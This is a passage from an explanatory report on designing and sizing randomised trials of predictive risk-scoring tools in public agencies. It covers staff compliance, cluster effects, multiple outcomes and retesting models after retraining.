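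The last two rows show that a trial on the model's list needs far fewer people if the model targets well, because halving a high risk is a larger change in percentage points than halving a low one.

### What happens when staff ignore the score

If staff follow only half the recommendations, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many cases. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share followed. In a trial that randomises access to a score, the relevant share is the proportion of decisions the score changes. If it changes one decision in ten, the trial needs about 100 times as many cases as one that could randomise the decisions themselves.

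Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that in OSHA's lottery, about 80% of the workplaces assigned to inspection received one within four years, but so did 24% of the others. Assignment raised the chance of an inspection by only 56 percentage points. In the planned analysis, assignment reduced serious injuries by 3% (p = 0.07), even though the trial had 13,251 workplaces.

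Johnson and colleagues later estimated the effect of an actual inspection at 9%. Dividing 3% by 0.56 gives only about 5%, so the rest of the increase must come from the timing of inspections or from changes to the sample and method. The evidence that inspections prevent injuries is good, but the size of the effect is less certain than the published figure makes it look.

If a trial drops the cases where staff ignored the score, the remaining cases are no longer a random selection. The Los Angeles pilot has this weakness. It is better to raise the share of scores that staff follow, before or during the trial. Los Angeles set up a specialist outreach team, and enrolment rose from 21% in the pilot to 35% in the trial. That increase alone reduces the number of people needed by almost two-thirds.

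Even so, the Los Angeles trial may be too small to detect an effect on homelessness. The researchers aim to enrol about 1,000 participants, which means contacting nearly 2,900 people if 35% enrol. With a control group also of about 2,900 and a 31% rate of homelessness, the trial could reliably detect a fall of about 10 points or more among those who enrol. The difference in the pilot was 4.3 points. A much larger control group would reduce the smallest detectable fall to only about 7 points, though adjusting for people's histories would lower it a little further.

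Whether that is good enough depends on the smallest benefit that would justify the programme, which costs a little over $12,000 per household. If it reduced homelessness by 10 percentage points, each household kept housed would cost about $120,000. At 4.3 points, the cost would be about $290,000. An agency should make this calculation before the trial and choose a sample large enough to detect the smallest benefit it would consider worth the cost.

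### Clusters and multiple outcomes

The formula assumes that every case is independent. Cases from the same office tend to have similar outcomes because they share staff, procedures and local conditions. If a trial randomises whole offices with m cases each, it needs more cases by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike cases in the same office are, from 0 (no more alike than cases in different offices) to 1 (identical). Suppose a trial has 40 offices with 100 cases each, and ρ is 0.02. The factor is 2.98, so the 4,000 cases are equivalent to about 1,340 independent ones. Doubling the cases in each office raises this only to about 1,610, while doubling the number of offices raises it to about 2,680. With 40 offices, the equivalent can't exceed 2,000, however many cases each office has.

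This is why having only 11 clusters limited the Welsh trial, despite its 230,000 patients. Randomising individual cases avoids the problem, and the larger Colorado trial did this by randomising families. But staff may then apply what they learn from scored cases to the others. Randomising offices requires more cases, so it is worth doing mainly when staff are likely to do this.

Measuring many outcomes makes false positives more likely. If outreach in Johnson County had no effect and the trial's 18 comparisons (six outcomes in three tiers) were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here giving 0.0028. The increase in mental health care among the top tier, with a p-value of 0.002, still passes, but no other result in that tier is close to passing.

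Using a stricter threshold to test six outcomes requires about 54% more cases. Naming one main outcome in advance requires no extra cases. The OSHA researchers did this, and they chose their statistical method without seeing which workplaces the lottery had picked. They simulated 500 lotteries in which the true effect had to be zero, and looked for the method that most reliably gave a precise estimate of zero.

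### What to retest when the model changes

A trial tests one version of a model, but agencies retrain their models regularly. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, work out what an old trial can establish about a new version. If both versions give the same output for a case, the old results still apply, with some allowance for how much staff trust the model. If the new version flags a kind of case that no version flagged in the trial, the trial provides no evidence about the flag's effect.

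Suppose the housing inspectorate tested its first model by giving it to randomly chosen offices and recording whether homes were safe a year later. A second version is more accurate and, like the first, flags 200 homes. Both versions flag 150 of the same homes.

| Homes | First version | Second version | Safe with first version | Safe with second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Flagged | Flagged | 80% | 80% to 100% |
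| 50 | Flagged | Not flagged | 70% | 60% |
| 50 | Not flagged | Flagged | 60% | 0% to 100% |
| All 250 | | | 74% | 60% to 92% |

The first row assumes that staff respond at least as well to a flag from a more accurate model. The second assumes that a home without a flag fares as it would in an office without the model, where 60% of such homes were safe. The range for all 250 homes is too wide to show whether the update is an improvement. If the inspectorate assumes that a flag never makes a home less safe, the bottom of the range rises to 72%, so the update would at worst do slightly worse than the first version.

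Chen and Oberst estimate these ranges by weighting, as in the inspection example. They divide each outcome by the chance that the trial assigned the case to a model that gave the matching output. They recommend testing several models in one trial, because a later version is more likely to match at least one of them on any given case. Testing several models also lets them check the assumption about trust. If it holds, outcomes for cases that two models both flag should be no worse under the more accurate model.

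Better accuracy does not by itself justify updating a model. In a simulation by Chen and Oberst, 48% of patients survive when doctors use a model that is right about 63% of patients, but 71% survive when they use one that is right about only 48%. The more accurate model raises alerts for the most obviously ill patients, whom doctors are already watching, while the other alerts doctors to patients they would have missed. The example is artificial, but the Welsh doctors who already knew most of the names on their lists were in much the same position.

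The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), a typical update report, compares the AUC of the new and old versions of another of the county's tools, which sets priorities for housing services. The new version's AUC was similar for the three original outcomes and substantially higher for homelessness, which the old version had not predicted well. This is a good reason to update, but AUC does not measure how many people moved on or off the priority list, or whether help works as well for the people newly added.

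After retraining, an agency should first run the new version alongside the old one without showing staff its results, and compare the two versions' inputs, flag rates and lists of flagged cases. It should then repeat the accuracy and fairness tests at the cut-off it will use, and check whether staff follow the new flags as often as the old ones. A new randomised trial is justified if the lists differ a lot, if the model now predicts a different outcome, or if the agency plans to act on the flags differently.

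An agency that keeps making some inspections at random can do much of this using existing records. The housing inspectorate could score last year's randomly inspected homes with the new version, using only what it knew before each visit, and estimate precision and recall with the same weights. It would have to leave those homes out of the training data.
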